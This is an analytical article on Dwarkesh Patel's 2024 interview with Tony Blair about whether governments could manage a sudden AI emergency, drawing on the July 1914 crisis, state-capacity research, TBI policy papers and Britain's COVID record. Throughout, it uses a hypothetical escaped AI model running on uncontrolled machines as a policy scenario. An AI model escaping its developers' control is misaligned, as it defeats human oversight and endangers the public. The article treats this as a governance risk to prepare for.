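# Tony Blair and Dwarkesh Patel on whether governments could handle an AI crisis: the "July 1914" exchange of 2024

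## What Patel asked and what Blair answered

On 26 June 2024 the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Tony Blair*, a fifty-minute interview with the former British prime minister. In the part about artificial intelligence (AI), Patel asked how well governments would deal with a sudden emergency caused by AI that they had to answer within days or weeks. He called this a "July 1914-type moment", after the diplomatic crisis that led to the First World War. Blair answered that governments could not deal with one right now, and that political leaders had to learn. Patel then asked whether governments' record in the COVID-19 pandemic was a reason to look to private companies instead.

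Blair was prime minister from 1997 to 2007. He is now executive chairman of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), which the World Economic Forum's introduction to *A Conversation with Sir Tony Blair* describes as a not-for-profit that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery. Blair told Patel that TBI works in "roughly 40" countries, often with its own staff living there and working beside the president's team. Patel was 23 and had a devoted audience in the technology industry, according to Shirreff (2024) in *How an Unknown Podcaster Bagged an Interview With Tony Blair*. The interview came out eight days before the British general election of 4 July, which Blair's Labour Party won, as he had expected.

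### The crisis of July 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. The historian Annika Mombauer describes the next five weeks in *July Crisis 1914*, published in 1914-1918-online. For more than three weeks, almost everything happened in secret between Vienna and Berlin. Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support on 5 July, and Austrian ministers drew up demands that they expected Serbia to refuse. They delivered these demands on 23 July with a forty-eight-hour deadline. Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavs, began preparing its army on 26 July. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and two days later Russia ordered general mobilisation, the calling-up of its whole army. By 1 August Germany was at war with Russia.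 It declared war on Russia's ally France on 3 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. Britain declared war on Germany that same day, twelve days after Austria-Hungary delivered its demands.

### The exchange

About ten minutes into the interview, Blair complained that new leaders tend to arrive with ambitions instead of the policies they need. He gave AI as an example of how hard policy can be, and called it the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. Patel said people in the AI industry find it "plausible, though potentially unlikely" that a July 1914 moment for AI will come in the next few years. It might follow from misuse of the technology or from a "warning shot", meaning an incident bad enough to reveal a danger before the full disaster. His examples were an escaped AI and a bioweapon made with AI's help. He asked whether the news would immediately set off a race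 between the West and China, in which each side speeds up for fear that the other will get ahead, and whether governments would have the technical competence to cope.

"Right now, definitely not," Blair said, because two groups hardly speak to each other. The policy makers, who govern, mostly fear the change makers, who build the technology, and the change makers want little to do with them because they think government gets in the way. Blair granted that a crisis of the kind Patel described might come "at some point". If it came now, he said, political leaders "wouldn't know where to begin". He was telling Labour that technology could not be an afterthought, because a government that had not got to grips with it would have no idea what to do in a crisis.

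Patel brought up COVID-19, which he thought was a technically simpler problem than an AI crisis, and asked whether the private sector should take the lead. Blair answered that governments would "absolutely depend" on AI developers to tell them what the choices were, but that politicians should do the choosing.

Patel's last and most practical question on the subject was whether Blair, as prime minister, would fire everybody and build a new department if the departments that deal with technology turned out to be as broken as many health agencies were. He ruled out in advance the answer that a task force would handle it. Blair never said whether he would fire anyone. He distinguished between having people with the skills to recognise what kind of crisis they face and being able to produce possible solutions. He then turned to the argument over regulating AI, in which some people fear the dangers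 and others fear losing the benefits. "Balancing those two things, that's what politics is about," he said. That is a fair description of how a parliament works on a bill over a couple of years, but it is less help to a cabinet that has just learned that an AI has escaped control.

Only Patel makes the 1914 comparison, and Blair does not take it up when Patel offers it. In a post that UnHerd (2024) reproduced, Patel advertised the interview as covering "What AI's July 1914 moment will look like from inside the cabinet". Blair gives no such account, and does not say who would be in the room, who the prime minister would call first, or what anyone could order.

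### Four things a government must be able to do

Blair's "definitely not" covers several failings at once. Political scientists call a government's ability to do what it sets out to do *state capacity*, though they disagree about what that ability consists of. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman reviewed many rival definitions and settled on three dimensions: raising revenue, using force, and running an administration. They wanted to compare whole countries over more than half a century. A scheme by Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich, published in a magazine of the London School of Economics, fits an emergency that lasts days better. They list the capacities to analyse what is going on, to monitor and enforce, to bring different bodies together, and to make things happen on the ground.

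State capacity in an AI crisis means being able to find out what is happening, decide what to do, compel others where needed, and carry out the decision. With the escaped AI, officials would first have to find out that a copy of the model was running on machines its makers did not control, and what it could do. Ministers might then have to choose between shutting down a data centre that hospitals also use and leaving the copy alone while engineers traced it. Somebody would need the legal power to order the owner of the machines to switch them off, and somebody would have to make sure that they were off and that no second copy was running elsewhere.

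Deciding fits awkwardly into this list. Hanson and Sigman deliberately leave political decisions out of their definition, since a state that chooses not to use a power still has it. That makes sense for comparing countries over decades, but less so in a crisis, when an ability is worth very little if nobody directs it in time. Blair cares most about deciding. On knowing, he says the developers will supply the facts, but he says almost nothing about compelling or carrying out in his answers about AI.

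Lodge and Wegrich agree with Blair that a government can draw some of its capacity from private providers. But they also note in the LSE magazine that in the 2008 financial crisis, regulators and the firms they supervised both had limited knowledge of the new financial products. A government that relies on AI developers for its facts is in trouble if the developers are surprised too, as they presumably would be by an escaped AI.

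### China and the intelligence services

Blair answered the part of Patel's opening question about competence but not the part about the race. He said "Leave aside all the geopolitics", and included America and China in that, because he wanted to stress how much the technology would change everything else.

Blair's closest answer comes more than half an hour later, when Patel asks about the 1990s. He says that China is a great power "as of right" and that he does not believe in containing it. But he also thinks that the Chinese system is "to some degree" hostile to the West's, and that the West therefore has to keep its military and technological superiority while leaving "space for cooperation and engagement".

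A government can pursue both superiority and cooperation in quiet years, but it might have to choose between them in a crisis like July 1914. If a dangerous model escaped from an American laboratory, an official who put superiority first would keep building and say nothing to Beijing. One who put cooperation first would call Beijing within hours, and would probably have to hand over technical details useful to a rival. Blair does not say which official he would overrule.

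A further difficulty is that years of open Western effort to stay ahead would shape what Chinese leaders assumed on the first day of an AI crisis, before anyone in London or Washington had decided anything. In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a debate with Trachtenberg and colleagues, the political scientist Robert Jervis describes explaining the prisoner's dilemma to first-year students. In this game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Jervis thinks that states on the brink of war play it once, with no second round in which to repair trust. Now and then a student asks who put the players in this situation, and that is a good question to put to Blair too.

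Blair was much more optimistic about the intelligence services. Patel asked how good they were at forward-looking problems such as AI or the next pandemic, down to "who's got the data center where". Blair replied of the American and British services, "They're all over this stuff now," then talked about cyber attacks and the war in Ukraine. It is unclear how that can be true if leaders would not know where to begin.

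Both claims can be true if they are about different people and different knowledge. Satellites and informants can locate a data centre, but they are less able to establish whether the model inside could help somebody make a pathogen. Ministers also don't automatically learn what an agency knows. Blair had just been talking about Iraq, which Britain invaded in 2003 on the strength of intelligence about weapons that turned out to be wrong, and he concluded that a leader has to "go much deeper" into what the services report. So the services may know a good deal while ministers lack the background to question it or act on it. On this reading, "wouldn't know where to begin" is mostly a complaint about how ministers make decisions.

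Blair offers no evidence for either claim, though, and names no exercise, incident or document. His claim about leaders deserves more weight, because he talks with heads of government all the time but had been out of office for seventeen years when he vouched for the spies. But TBI exists to advise leaders who feel they need help with technology, which gives Blair, as its chairman, a reason to stress how lost they are.

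### How far the comparison holds

"History can be a good friend of confirmation bias," the historian Michael Neiberg wrote in *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* (2018). This is especially true of 1914, where people can find support for almost any view of crises.

The most obvious difference from Blair's picture is that the great powers of 1914 had plans. Hamilton notes in *War Planning* that five of the six went to war broadly as their planners had intended. Germany expected to face France and Russia together, so its General Staff planned to defeat France in about forty days, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then turn east. Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2021) describes planners who fixed each day's destination in advance. After they gave up their separate plan for a campaign in the east in 1913, Germany could not fight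 Russia without attacking France first.

The German plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. When the Germans learned of Russia's preparations in late July, their generals began to worry about delay. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, wrote that the position was becoming "from day to day more unfavorable for us". The need for speed, along with prior commitments, limited what the statesmen could do. Blair, by contrast, is worried about leaders who have no plan.

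Yet the plans of 1914 were military ones, and there was often little planning above that level. Germany had meticulous timetables for moving its army but no overall plan for the war. Only the emperor could coordinate the military, political and economic sides, and Stein judges that the task completely overwhelmed him. Hamilton calls much of the planning "murky" and reports that at one point two groups of Italian leaders were starting to carry out two different plans. A minister in 1914 who had to think about the crisis as a whole was perhaps not much better off than one of Blair's ministers.

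This is awkward for Blair's division of labour, in which experts set out the options and politicians choose, because Berlin had a very similar one. Stein finds that Germany's political leaders approved the General Staff's plans and voluntarily accepted its authority over them. At the last minute, a misunderstanding persuaded Berlin that Britain might stay neutral. Mombauer recounts attempts to send the army east only, but the General Staff had dropped that option the year before. Politicians who depend on AI companies to tell them "what the choice is" will likewise choose from the options the companies have thought to prepare.

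Other parts of the comparison, such as distraction and the fear of falling behind, hold up well. The British government spent much of July 1914 preoccupied with Ireland, and Blair tells Patel elsewhere in the interview that government is "a conspiracy of distraction". German planners calculated that Russia would be too strong to beat by 1917, and as early as December 1912 Moltke had said of a future war "the sooner, the better". A government that expects a rival's AI to overtake its own within two years could reason the same way.

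The comparison with July 1914 is weakest at the start of the crisis. Officials in Vienna and Berlin deliberately turned a murder into a confrontation between states. An escaped AI, or a terrorist with a bioweapon, might have no government behind it, in which case Washington and Beijing would share an enemy. But they would have to believe that no government was responsible. The day after the assassination in Sarajevo, the Austrian chief of staff was demanding mobilisation against Serbia, with no direct evidence that Belgrade was responsible.

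Historians also disagree about whether anyone lost control in 1914, and much of what Patel's comparison implies depends on who is right. Barbara Tuchman wrote in 1962 that "the pull of military schedules" dragged the heads of state forward. Van Evera argues that a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that whoever attacked would have the advantage, helped make the crisis uncontrollable. Lieber disagrees, arguing in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* that German leaders chose war expecting it to be long and bloody. Mombauer is closer to Lieber on this point, writing that the crisis did not end peacefully because "not everyone wanted to prevent a war".

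Marc Trachtenberg, in his debate with Jervis and colleagues, partly agrees with each side. At three in the morning on 30 July, the German chancellor told Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement, but Russia's general mobilisation later that day ended that effort. Trachtenberg adds, however, that only the danger of war had made anyone negotiate seriously.

Blair was right to treat competence as the central issue if events moved too fast for the statesmen of 1914, because the remedy would then be better-prepared governments. Preparation is much less reassuring if some of those statesmen chose to risk war. A government that can know, decide, compel and carry out can contain an AI crisis, but it can equally use one to get ahead of a rival. Blair did not address the question about China, which is whether a government would do that.

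## Blair's case: governments can learn to govern AI

Blair told Patel that people should treat government as a professional discipline, with lessons about what has worked and what hasn't, rather than as a branch of politics. His optimism about AI depends on this view, because if governments handle new technology badly when their leaders lack a skill, the leaders can learn it or hire people who have it.

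### Why new leaders struggle

Blair had never held a ministerial post before he became prime minister, and he thinks politics is probably the only walk of life that gives so much power to people with "absolutely zero qualifications or experience". A leader has to be a great persuader to win an election and then a great chief executive to run the country. Blair says his first five years in office were in some ways the easiest, and that his government only really started to reform health care, education and criminal justice in the second half of his premiership. With hindsight he would have given officials much clearer directions and moved people faster. If it took him five years to learn the job, a prime minister who faces an AI crisis in the first few months will be poorly prepared for it.

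New leaders also have to work with officials who were there before them and expect to outlast them. Blair calls the problem "a conspiracy for inertia" and rejects the theory of a "deep state" that plots against elected politicians. He says permanent officials see the politician as temporary and believe they would manage the status quo in the right way if everyone left them alone. Even honest, hard-working officials can produce this inertia. If an AI escaped, there would be no status quo for them to manage.

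Blair also says that leaders confuse ambitions with policies. When he asks for their policies, they often give him a list of "general expressions of good intention". Promising to keep the public safe from dangerous AI would be an ambition. A policy would require the dull work of deciding in advance which official can order a data centre to shut down, on what evidence, and who compensates the owner if it was a false alarm.

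Leaders rarely have time for such work, because events, crises and scandals take up their days. TBI sometimes compares a leader's priorities with their diary, and Blair says those priorities can get as little as 4 per cent of the leader's time, or less than two and a half hours in a sixty-hour week. He doesn't say how many leaders TBI has studied or how it counted, so the figure is best read as an anecdote. A July 1914 moment would immediately focus the cabinet on the crisis, but the damage would come from the failure to prepare in the years before.

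### The four Ps and Singapore

Blair's remedy is what he calls the four Ps of government. Leaders should *prioritise*, because leaders who try to do everything get nothing done. They should find the right *policy*, which often means bringing in outsiders who know the subject. They need the right *personnel*, though Blair thinks a country needs surprisingly few good people in the core positions. They should also manage *performance* by staying with a decision until officials have put it into practice. He thinks this holds for both the United States and a small African country.

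Blair's model is Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, whom he visited in the 1990s while leading the Labour Party. "Why are you seeing me?" Lee asked, since Labour had always hated him. Blair credits Lee with three decisions that look obvious today but met strong opposition at the time. Everyone in Singapore would speak English, although critics wanted a local language for a new country. Singapore would bring in the best managers and thinkers from anywhere, even Britain, with which it had disputes. It would also tolerate no corruption and pay its political leaders very well to help keep them honest.

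The example shows what Blair means by a policy. Wanting Singapore to be prosperous would have been an ambition, whereas a decision to use English was something every school could act on immediately. The example also shows how few decisions a leader may need to get right.

The four Ps take time, though, which seriously limits their use as a guide to an AI crisis. Lee was prime minister from 1959 to 1990, long enough to see his decisions through, and he did not have to make them over a weekend. No government can recruit a department or manage its performance in a week. The four Ps can help in a July 1914 moment only if a leader has already used them to prepare for one.

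### How much depends on the leader

When Patel asks how much of a country's success comes from its leaders, Blair says that the quality of governance "is the determinant" and that leadership is a big part of it. He argues that capital and technology can move anywhere, so any country with good leadership can succeed. As examples, he compares pairs of neighbours that he thinks began with similar chances: Poland and Ukraine, Rwanda and Burundi, and the two Koreas.

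These pairs differ in much more than leadership. Blair says that Poland and Ukraine both came out of the Soviet Union, but Poland was never part of it and had kept a state of its own. He also credits Poland's success to joining the European Union, which required huge reforms. Ukraine had no such offer in those years, so the EU may explain the difference as much as Polish leaders do. Rwanda suffered the genocide of 1994, as Blair points out, but Burundi fought a long civil war of its own, and he judges Rwanda a success because it is "one of the most respected countries in Africa". The two Koreas are the most convincing pair, because they shared a language and a history until 1945. After that they lived under opposed political and economic systems with rival superpowers behind them, so they are good evidence that institutions matter but much weaker evidence about who should run them.

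Patel objected that the United States and Britain have had good and bad leaders without much change in the quality of government. Blair's own account of inertia supports this objection, because if permanent officials can wear down almost any newcomer, it should matter little who the newcomer is. Blair answered that good leaders build good institutions, and mentioned Lee again, along with Deng Xiaoping, who opened up China's economy after Mao's death.

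Most prime ministers inherit their institutions, unlike Lee and Deng, who were founders or close to it. AI is a partial exception, because in 2024 hardly any government had old institutions for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. A leader who cared about the subject could still design new ones. Blair's belief in leadership is therefore more plausible for AI than for, say, the tax office.

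### Why politicians should decide

Blair wants experts to set out the options and elected leaders to choose between them, because "when you decide, you divide". Any serious decision leaves some people worse off, and knowing how a technology works doesn't qualify anyone to choose who those people will be.

If the escaped copy is in a data centre that hospitals also use, engineers can estimate the chance that it will spread and say which hospital systems would fail if somebody cut the power. But they have no special knowledge of how many cancelled operations are worth accepting to remove a one-in-ten chance of something much worse. A prime minister doesn't know either, but voters can remove a prime minister. Blair adds that someone will attack the decision either way, which is another reason to give it to a person whose job includes taking the blame.

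Later in the interview, Blair argues that leaders should put policy first and politics second, working out the right answer and only then how to win support for it. "There is a right answer, by the way," he says. This fits badly with his earlier argument. If there is a right answer about shutting down the data centre, it is hard to see why experts should not give the order. Blair could reply that there are right answers about what works, while politicians settle what the country wants. That is reasonable for many reforms, but the two questions are harder to separate in an emergency, because an adviser who leaves out an option for being too disruptive has already made part of the political choice.

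The division of labour also requires ministers to know when their advisers are wrong or have a stake in the result. Blair says little about this in the interview, but he had discussed it at length a year earlier.

### The plan of June 2023

In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) set out what Britain should do about AI. William Hague had led the Conservative Party against Blair, so the two were offering a plan that either party could adopt. They warned that the power of companies controlling advanced AI could "exceed that of the state itself", and that competition gives these companies reasons to put safety second. Existing government bodies lacked the expertise to question the laboratories properly, and a state cannot regulate technology that it can't understand or predict.

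They therefore wanted the state to have its own knowledge of AI. Their main proposal was a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test advanced models, find ways to contain them and stay close to the frontier without pushing it further. A technical expert would run it, free from normal civil service rules. As a guide to scale, Blair and Hague cited Google DeepMind, the London-based AI company, which had been spending about £1 billion a year. They preferred no laboratory to one with too little money to make a difference. Companies might at first share their code and other details of their models voluntarily, and the law might later require them to. Sentinel could also judge whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years and "help coordinate a slowing-down of capabilities".

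Other proposals dealt with crises more directly. Officials would use wargames to rehearse possible futures, and the government's AI office would have a team that included specialists in law and crisis response. Blair and Hague wanted a British version of Finland's National Defence Courses, beginning with AI. The Finnish courses bring together leaders from government, business and charities for a month that includes a simulated crisis. Companies that rent out computing power would check who their largest customers were, and the government would require or encourage laboratories to report their biggest training runs. These records would give anyone searching for an escaped model a place to start.

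Blair and Hague also said more about China than Blair did a year later. They assumed that no government would want AI to pose large, uncontrollable risks, and that China's Communist Party had its own reasons for wanting controllable AI. They therefore argued that Britain should talk to Beijing directly, beginning with loose principles that nobody would enforce, and seek an agreement among all nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. This would not prevent a race between the West and China, but officials on both sides might already have met before a crisis came.

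All this answers Patel's question about broken departments far better than Blair did in the interview. It covers finding out what is happening and, to some extent, forcing companies to cooperate, but it oddly neglects decision-making. For the wargames, Blair and Hague listed senior civil servants, special advisers and junior ministers, but not the prime minister, who would have to make the decision in a real crisis.

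### From the crisis to the public services

In 2023, besides preparing for danger, Blair and Hague imagined every child having an AI mentor and people receiving benefits without applying. In May 2024, a month before the Patel interview, the Tony Blair Institute and the AI company Faculty published *Governing in the Age of AI*, which presented a new model of the state with technology as its driving force.

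Blair calls this programme the Reimagined State. He told Patel that governments did little in the eighteenth century and a great deal by the twentieth, and that technology now allows a "much more strategic" government, which sets a framework and leaves more room for competition within it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Reimagined State* lists benefits including personalised health care, better education and safer streets.

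TBI did keep working on policy for dangerous models. For *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), published that September, it brought together people from industry, universities and civil society. The group recommended binding duties on the best-resourced developers to manage and report risks, and a system for reporting incidents after a model's release. They wanted the AI Safety Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, to be independent but not a regulator, because they thought becoming one would lose it the companies' trust. Blair and Hague, by contrast, had hoped that Sentinel would grow into an international regulator. The group also judged that the models of 2024 posed only limited risks to cyber security and national security.

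By 2026 Blair was much more worried. In the Tony Blair Institute essay *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future* (26 May 2026), he warned that "someone sitting in their front room" would soon be able to hack into and shut down the computer systems behind essential national infrastructure. He called such dangers existential. This is the best evidence that he was still thinking about a July 1914 moment.

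But the warning is only part of one sentence in a long essay, and none of the ten points in his agenda for Britain is about preventing such an attack or recovering from it. The ninth, which he calls "most important of all", is to reorganise the whole of government around harnessing the technological revolution. The tenth is a Reimagined State with lower taxes and spending, in which government is "enabling not directing". He wants a new workforce with specialist technical skills because he thinks retraining civil servants would not be enough.

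He also wants ministers from outside Parliament to run some departments. This would help with the inexperience he described to Patel, although the experience he asks for is in "change management", not in AI. The proposal also weakens his case for letting politicians decide, which relied on voters being able to remove them. Blair promises "special provision" to hold outside ministers accountable but does not say what it would be, which would matter to the public if such a minister had to choose between the hospitals and the escaped model.

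Blair thinks governments can learn to govern AI, but two years after the Patel interview he was still complaining that Britain was unprepared. In the essay he wrote that the Labour government formed in 2024 had no "worked-out, coherent plan" and that people in most countries had no idea what was coming.

### Labour's critics and Oracle's money

The essay appeared while Labour was arguing over whether to replace Keir Starmer as prime minister. Critics in the party said that Blair neglected inequality and democratic choice. In *The Future Demands a Radical Response*, Blair (2026) replied that he shared the party's aim of spreading power, wealth and opportunity, and that they disagreed only about how to do it. He wrote that AI could make society fairer if it improved public services, but could become "a new source of inequality" if only some people could get its benefits.

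Blair answered the charge of technocracy by saying that the word comes from the Greek for power and skill. That is true, but the objection is about who holds the power. Blair treats the goals as agreed and the means as a matter for careful study, yet governments often decide both at once when they make decisions about AI. A government that adopts AI quickly and deals with the job losses later has chosen who will bear the risk, and people who share Blair's goals can reasonably object to that choice.

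The criticism also matters in a crisis, when the government may need the public to put up with closed hospitals or a week without online banking because of evidence that ministers cannot publish. People who already suspect that the government serves the technology companies are less likely to accept this.

That suspicion extends to TBI, which receives large sums from Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, and a government that rebuilds itself around AI needs a lot of both. In the same article, Blair said he believed in the AI revolution because he was studying what was happening and it was "blowing my mind", not because his institute had been "bought off by tech bros".

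TBI's funding does not affect whether civil servants resist change or the case for letting elected leaders decide. It matters more for claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as the 4 per cent figure, and for what TBI chooses to emphasise. TBI's 2023 proposal that cloud companies check their largest customers would have put a burden on firms like Oracle. It would be a reason for concern if TBI recommended only things that Oracle would like.

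### Is adopting AI a way to prepare?

In July 2026 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) published *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, about the public's growing hostility to AI, which it calls the "techlash". TBI's own polling found that 45 per cent of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and only 16 per cent as an opportunity. The paper opposed bans on new data centres and urged governments to win people over with quick, visible improvements to public services.

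In the same commentary, TBI discussed the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. It concluded that public anxiety and hasty political reactions had helped to hold back nuclear energy for decades. "AI has not had an equivalent moment," TBI wrote. This is very close to Patel's question, but Patel wanted to know whether a government could cope with the accident, while TBI worried that governments would overreact and lose the benefits. TBI made no recommendations about the first days after an accident.

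TBI also wrote that frontier development "will continue regardless of national policy choices". This is probably right for a single country of Britain's size. But in 2023 Blair and Hague wanted Britain to help several countries slow down together, and the July commentary does not discuss this option.

The emphasis changed a little in September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed calls to pace development. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, reports that the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) called for a much bigger system of independent testing and an overhaul of government to make more use of AI. TBI warned that "doing less" could reduce countries' growth and security. Its list of publications, *Shaping policy & debate*, includes a report on testing whose subtitle gives the purpose as "Confident Adoption of Safe AI". Independent testing would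 help a government understand dangerous models, whatever the purpose of the testing. But testing a model before release is different from planning how to respond if it passes and later behaves unexpectedly.

Blair's programme now puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly, although that was always part of it. The best defence of this shift, and one that fits what Blair told Patel, is that adopting AI helps governments prepare. Officials who use AI every day should be better at judging what a company tells them about it, and a department with its own engineers can ask them for advice.

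Blair's argument is partly convincing. Daily use would make ministers and officials less helpless, but they would learn very little about tracing an escaped model from running an AI system that pays benefits. Adoption also makes some emergency measures more disruptive. If hospitals, tax offices and police forces all depend on a few AI models, a minister who orders one switched off may stop much of the government's work. A government that follows Blair's advice on adoption therefore has a greater need for the wargames he and Hague proposed in 2023, and for services that can run for a while without AI.

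## The case for relying on private firms, and the lesson of COVID

Blair's case depends on governments learning before a crisis comes. Patel doubted that they would, mainly because of how they had handled COVID-19.

### Patel's two arguments

Patel began with the mistakes governments made over testing and vaccines. He was even more alarmed that these mistakes were "so correlated". "No Western government, maybe no government, got COVID right," he told Blair. If nearly all governments fail in the same way, the fault probably lies in how governments work rather than in particular leaders, and new leaders won't fix it. Patel added that a pandemic is technically simpler than an AI crisis, because people had made and distributed vaccines before. A government that fails at the easier task will presumably fail at the harder one. He suggested that perhaps people should be "fundamentally averse to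 a government-led answer" and hope that the private sector can solve the problem.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because Patel gives reasons to expect governments to do badly in an AI crisis but none to expect companies to do better. The failures he mentions are mostly cases of governments doing too little. He thought that more testing and faster vaccination could have made lockdowns unnecessary, and a stronger state could have provided both.

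About twenty minutes later, Patel also argued that information technology had improved services people buy in a market much more than it had improved public services. If the public sector was bad at absorbing computers, it might be bad at absorbing AI too, so he asked whether countries should "just privatize healthcare and education as much as possible".

This assumes that ownership made the difference, but medicine seems to be slow to adopt computers whoever owns the hospital. Most American hospitals are private, yet in 2008 fewer than one in ten had even a basic electronic record system. By 2015 more than eight in ten had one, after Congress offered hospitals billions of dollars to install them. Private schools and hospitals, whatever their merits, also would not help a government find an escaped AI.

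Patel put these points to Blair as questions, and Patel's later writing shows that he does not hold the laissez-faire view that government should mostly leave AI, and more of what AI can improve, to private firms. In his March 2026 essay *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he rejects both purely private and purely governmental control. He puts his hope in political norms like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, backed by competition among several powers. He wrote the essay after the US government had penalised the AI company Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. By then he was worried about what a highly capable government might do with AI.

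### The laissez-faire view

The policy analyst Adam Thierer makes a serious case for the laissez-faire view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls markets a "discovery process" because nobody knows in advance which AI designs or business models will work, and competing firms find out by trying them. If the government owned part of the industry, he argues, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, with no comparable way to discover their mistakes. Thierer was responding to proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's for the public to own half of the large AI companies. He accepts broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

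In September 2026, Koopman reports, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed predictions of human extinction by 2030 as "not grounded in science". He said developers should move "as fast as we can" without compromising safety. He may be right, but he has an obvious interest in speed because Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use.

A third argument is about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry makes the rules meant to restrain it serve its own interests. A large AI company can easily afford the lawyers and testers a licensing system would require, but a new competitor may not. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to obtain such rules.

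Some people also distrust the state because of what it might do with its power. The economist Russ Roberts discussed this with the policy writer Dean Ball. The Hoover Institution (2026) introduced their interview with a warning that powerful AI may arrive when the American republic is "least equipped to govern it". The investor Marc Andreessen joked that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. The podcaster Robert Wiblin calls this "completely wrong", and he is right that these people need not be hypocrites. A person can want a law that binds every developer equally and still object when a ministry punishes one company for the terms of its contract.

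Defenders of the laissez-faire view often combine three independent claims: that governments are incompetent, that regulation stifles innovation, and that private provision is better. An incompetent government may be just as bad at buying services from companies as at running them itself. Even excellent regulators can slow down new products, because checking takes time. Private provision usually works well when customers can compare suppliers and leave a bad one, which they can't do with a lockdown. Patel's COVID argument is about incompetence, but his conclusion also depends on the claim that private provision is better.

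### What Blair conceded

Blair agreed with much of this. He said the countries that did best had handed vaccine production to the private sector and told it to "run with it". He also conceded that a public service that stops innovating carries on and gets worse, whereas a company would go out of business. He said the hardest part of reforming public services was getting them to keep innovating.

But vaccine makers could not decide whether to close schools. Blair described COVID as plainly worse than ordinary flu but not as bad as the bubonic plague, which made it hard to judge how much of normal life to stop. Sweden more or less let the disease spread, while China locked down completely and could not change course when the Omicron variant made it impossible to keep the virus out. Blair thought lockdowns had probably done more harm than good in developing countries. He said scientists and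 companies could inform decisions about restrictions, but "you can't really leave it to those people". When UnHerd quoted the remark, it replaced "those people" with "[politicians]", which reverses his meaning.

Blair gave a different answer on privatisation, saying that the public will expect government to look after the public interest and that people in America and Britain won't agree to hand everything to "these tech giants". He added that critics might call the government useless at protecting the public interest, but "that's another matter". Patel, however, had raised that very issue. Blair may well be right about what voters will accept, but the government they insist on could still fail them.

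### Britain in early 2020

Britain's record supports Patel's low opinion of governments. More than 235,000 people in the UK had died with COVID by the end of 2023, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. In 2019 many people at home and abroad thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, published in July 2024, the inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, called this belief "dangerously mistaken". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and nobody had properly tested it. Officials had prepared for influenza, and they had no system for testing and contact tracing that they could expand quickly.

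The first failure was in tracking the virus. Government scientists had a working test in January 2020, but laboratories could process only 2,100 tests a day on 8 March, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). That month officials stopped most testing outside hospitals because they lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, which cites Hallett's seventh report. Ministers therefore could not tell how far the virus had spread, and the health department wrongly assured them that the country was ready.

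They were also slow to decide. Hallett called February "a lost month". Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) notes that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee that month, and that government activity slowed during the school holiday. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times as many cases as officials had estimated. The government advised people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

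In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Modelling suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. Infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay meant that roughly four times as many people were infected when the restrictions began. The estimate of deaths prevented depends on the model's assumptions about how people would have behaved, and it covers only the first wave. Hallett also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made a compulsory lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

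The same thing happened in the autumn. The governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast acted too late or too weakly, and all four UK governments failed to prepare for the more contagious Alpha variant, which Hallett judged "entirely foreseeable". When the Delta variant arrived in the spring of 2021, they delayed lifting restrictions to give the vaccination programme more time. This is some evidence for Blair's belief that governments can learn, but learning took them a year and two waves of deaths, and they would not have that long in an AI crisis that lasted a few weeks.

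### Did every government fail in the same way?

Patel's claim that failure was almost universal is much weaker. Researchers usually compare countries by *excess mortality*, the number of deaths above what a normal year would bring, because it does not depend on how many people each country tested. Australia and New Zealand closed their borders early and had fewer deaths than expected in 2020. Peru locked down within days of its first cases but still had one of the highest rates of excess deaths in the world. Sweden, which never ordered a general lockdown, did better than Britain over the first two years but much worse than neighbouring Norway in 2020.

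There were differences within the UK too. In the autumn of 2020, Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England went into a second national lockdown. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) describes the testing and tracing systems of South Korea and Germany as far more effective than Britain's. The chambers' lawyers were arguing for bereaved families, but few people would dispute the point about South Korea.

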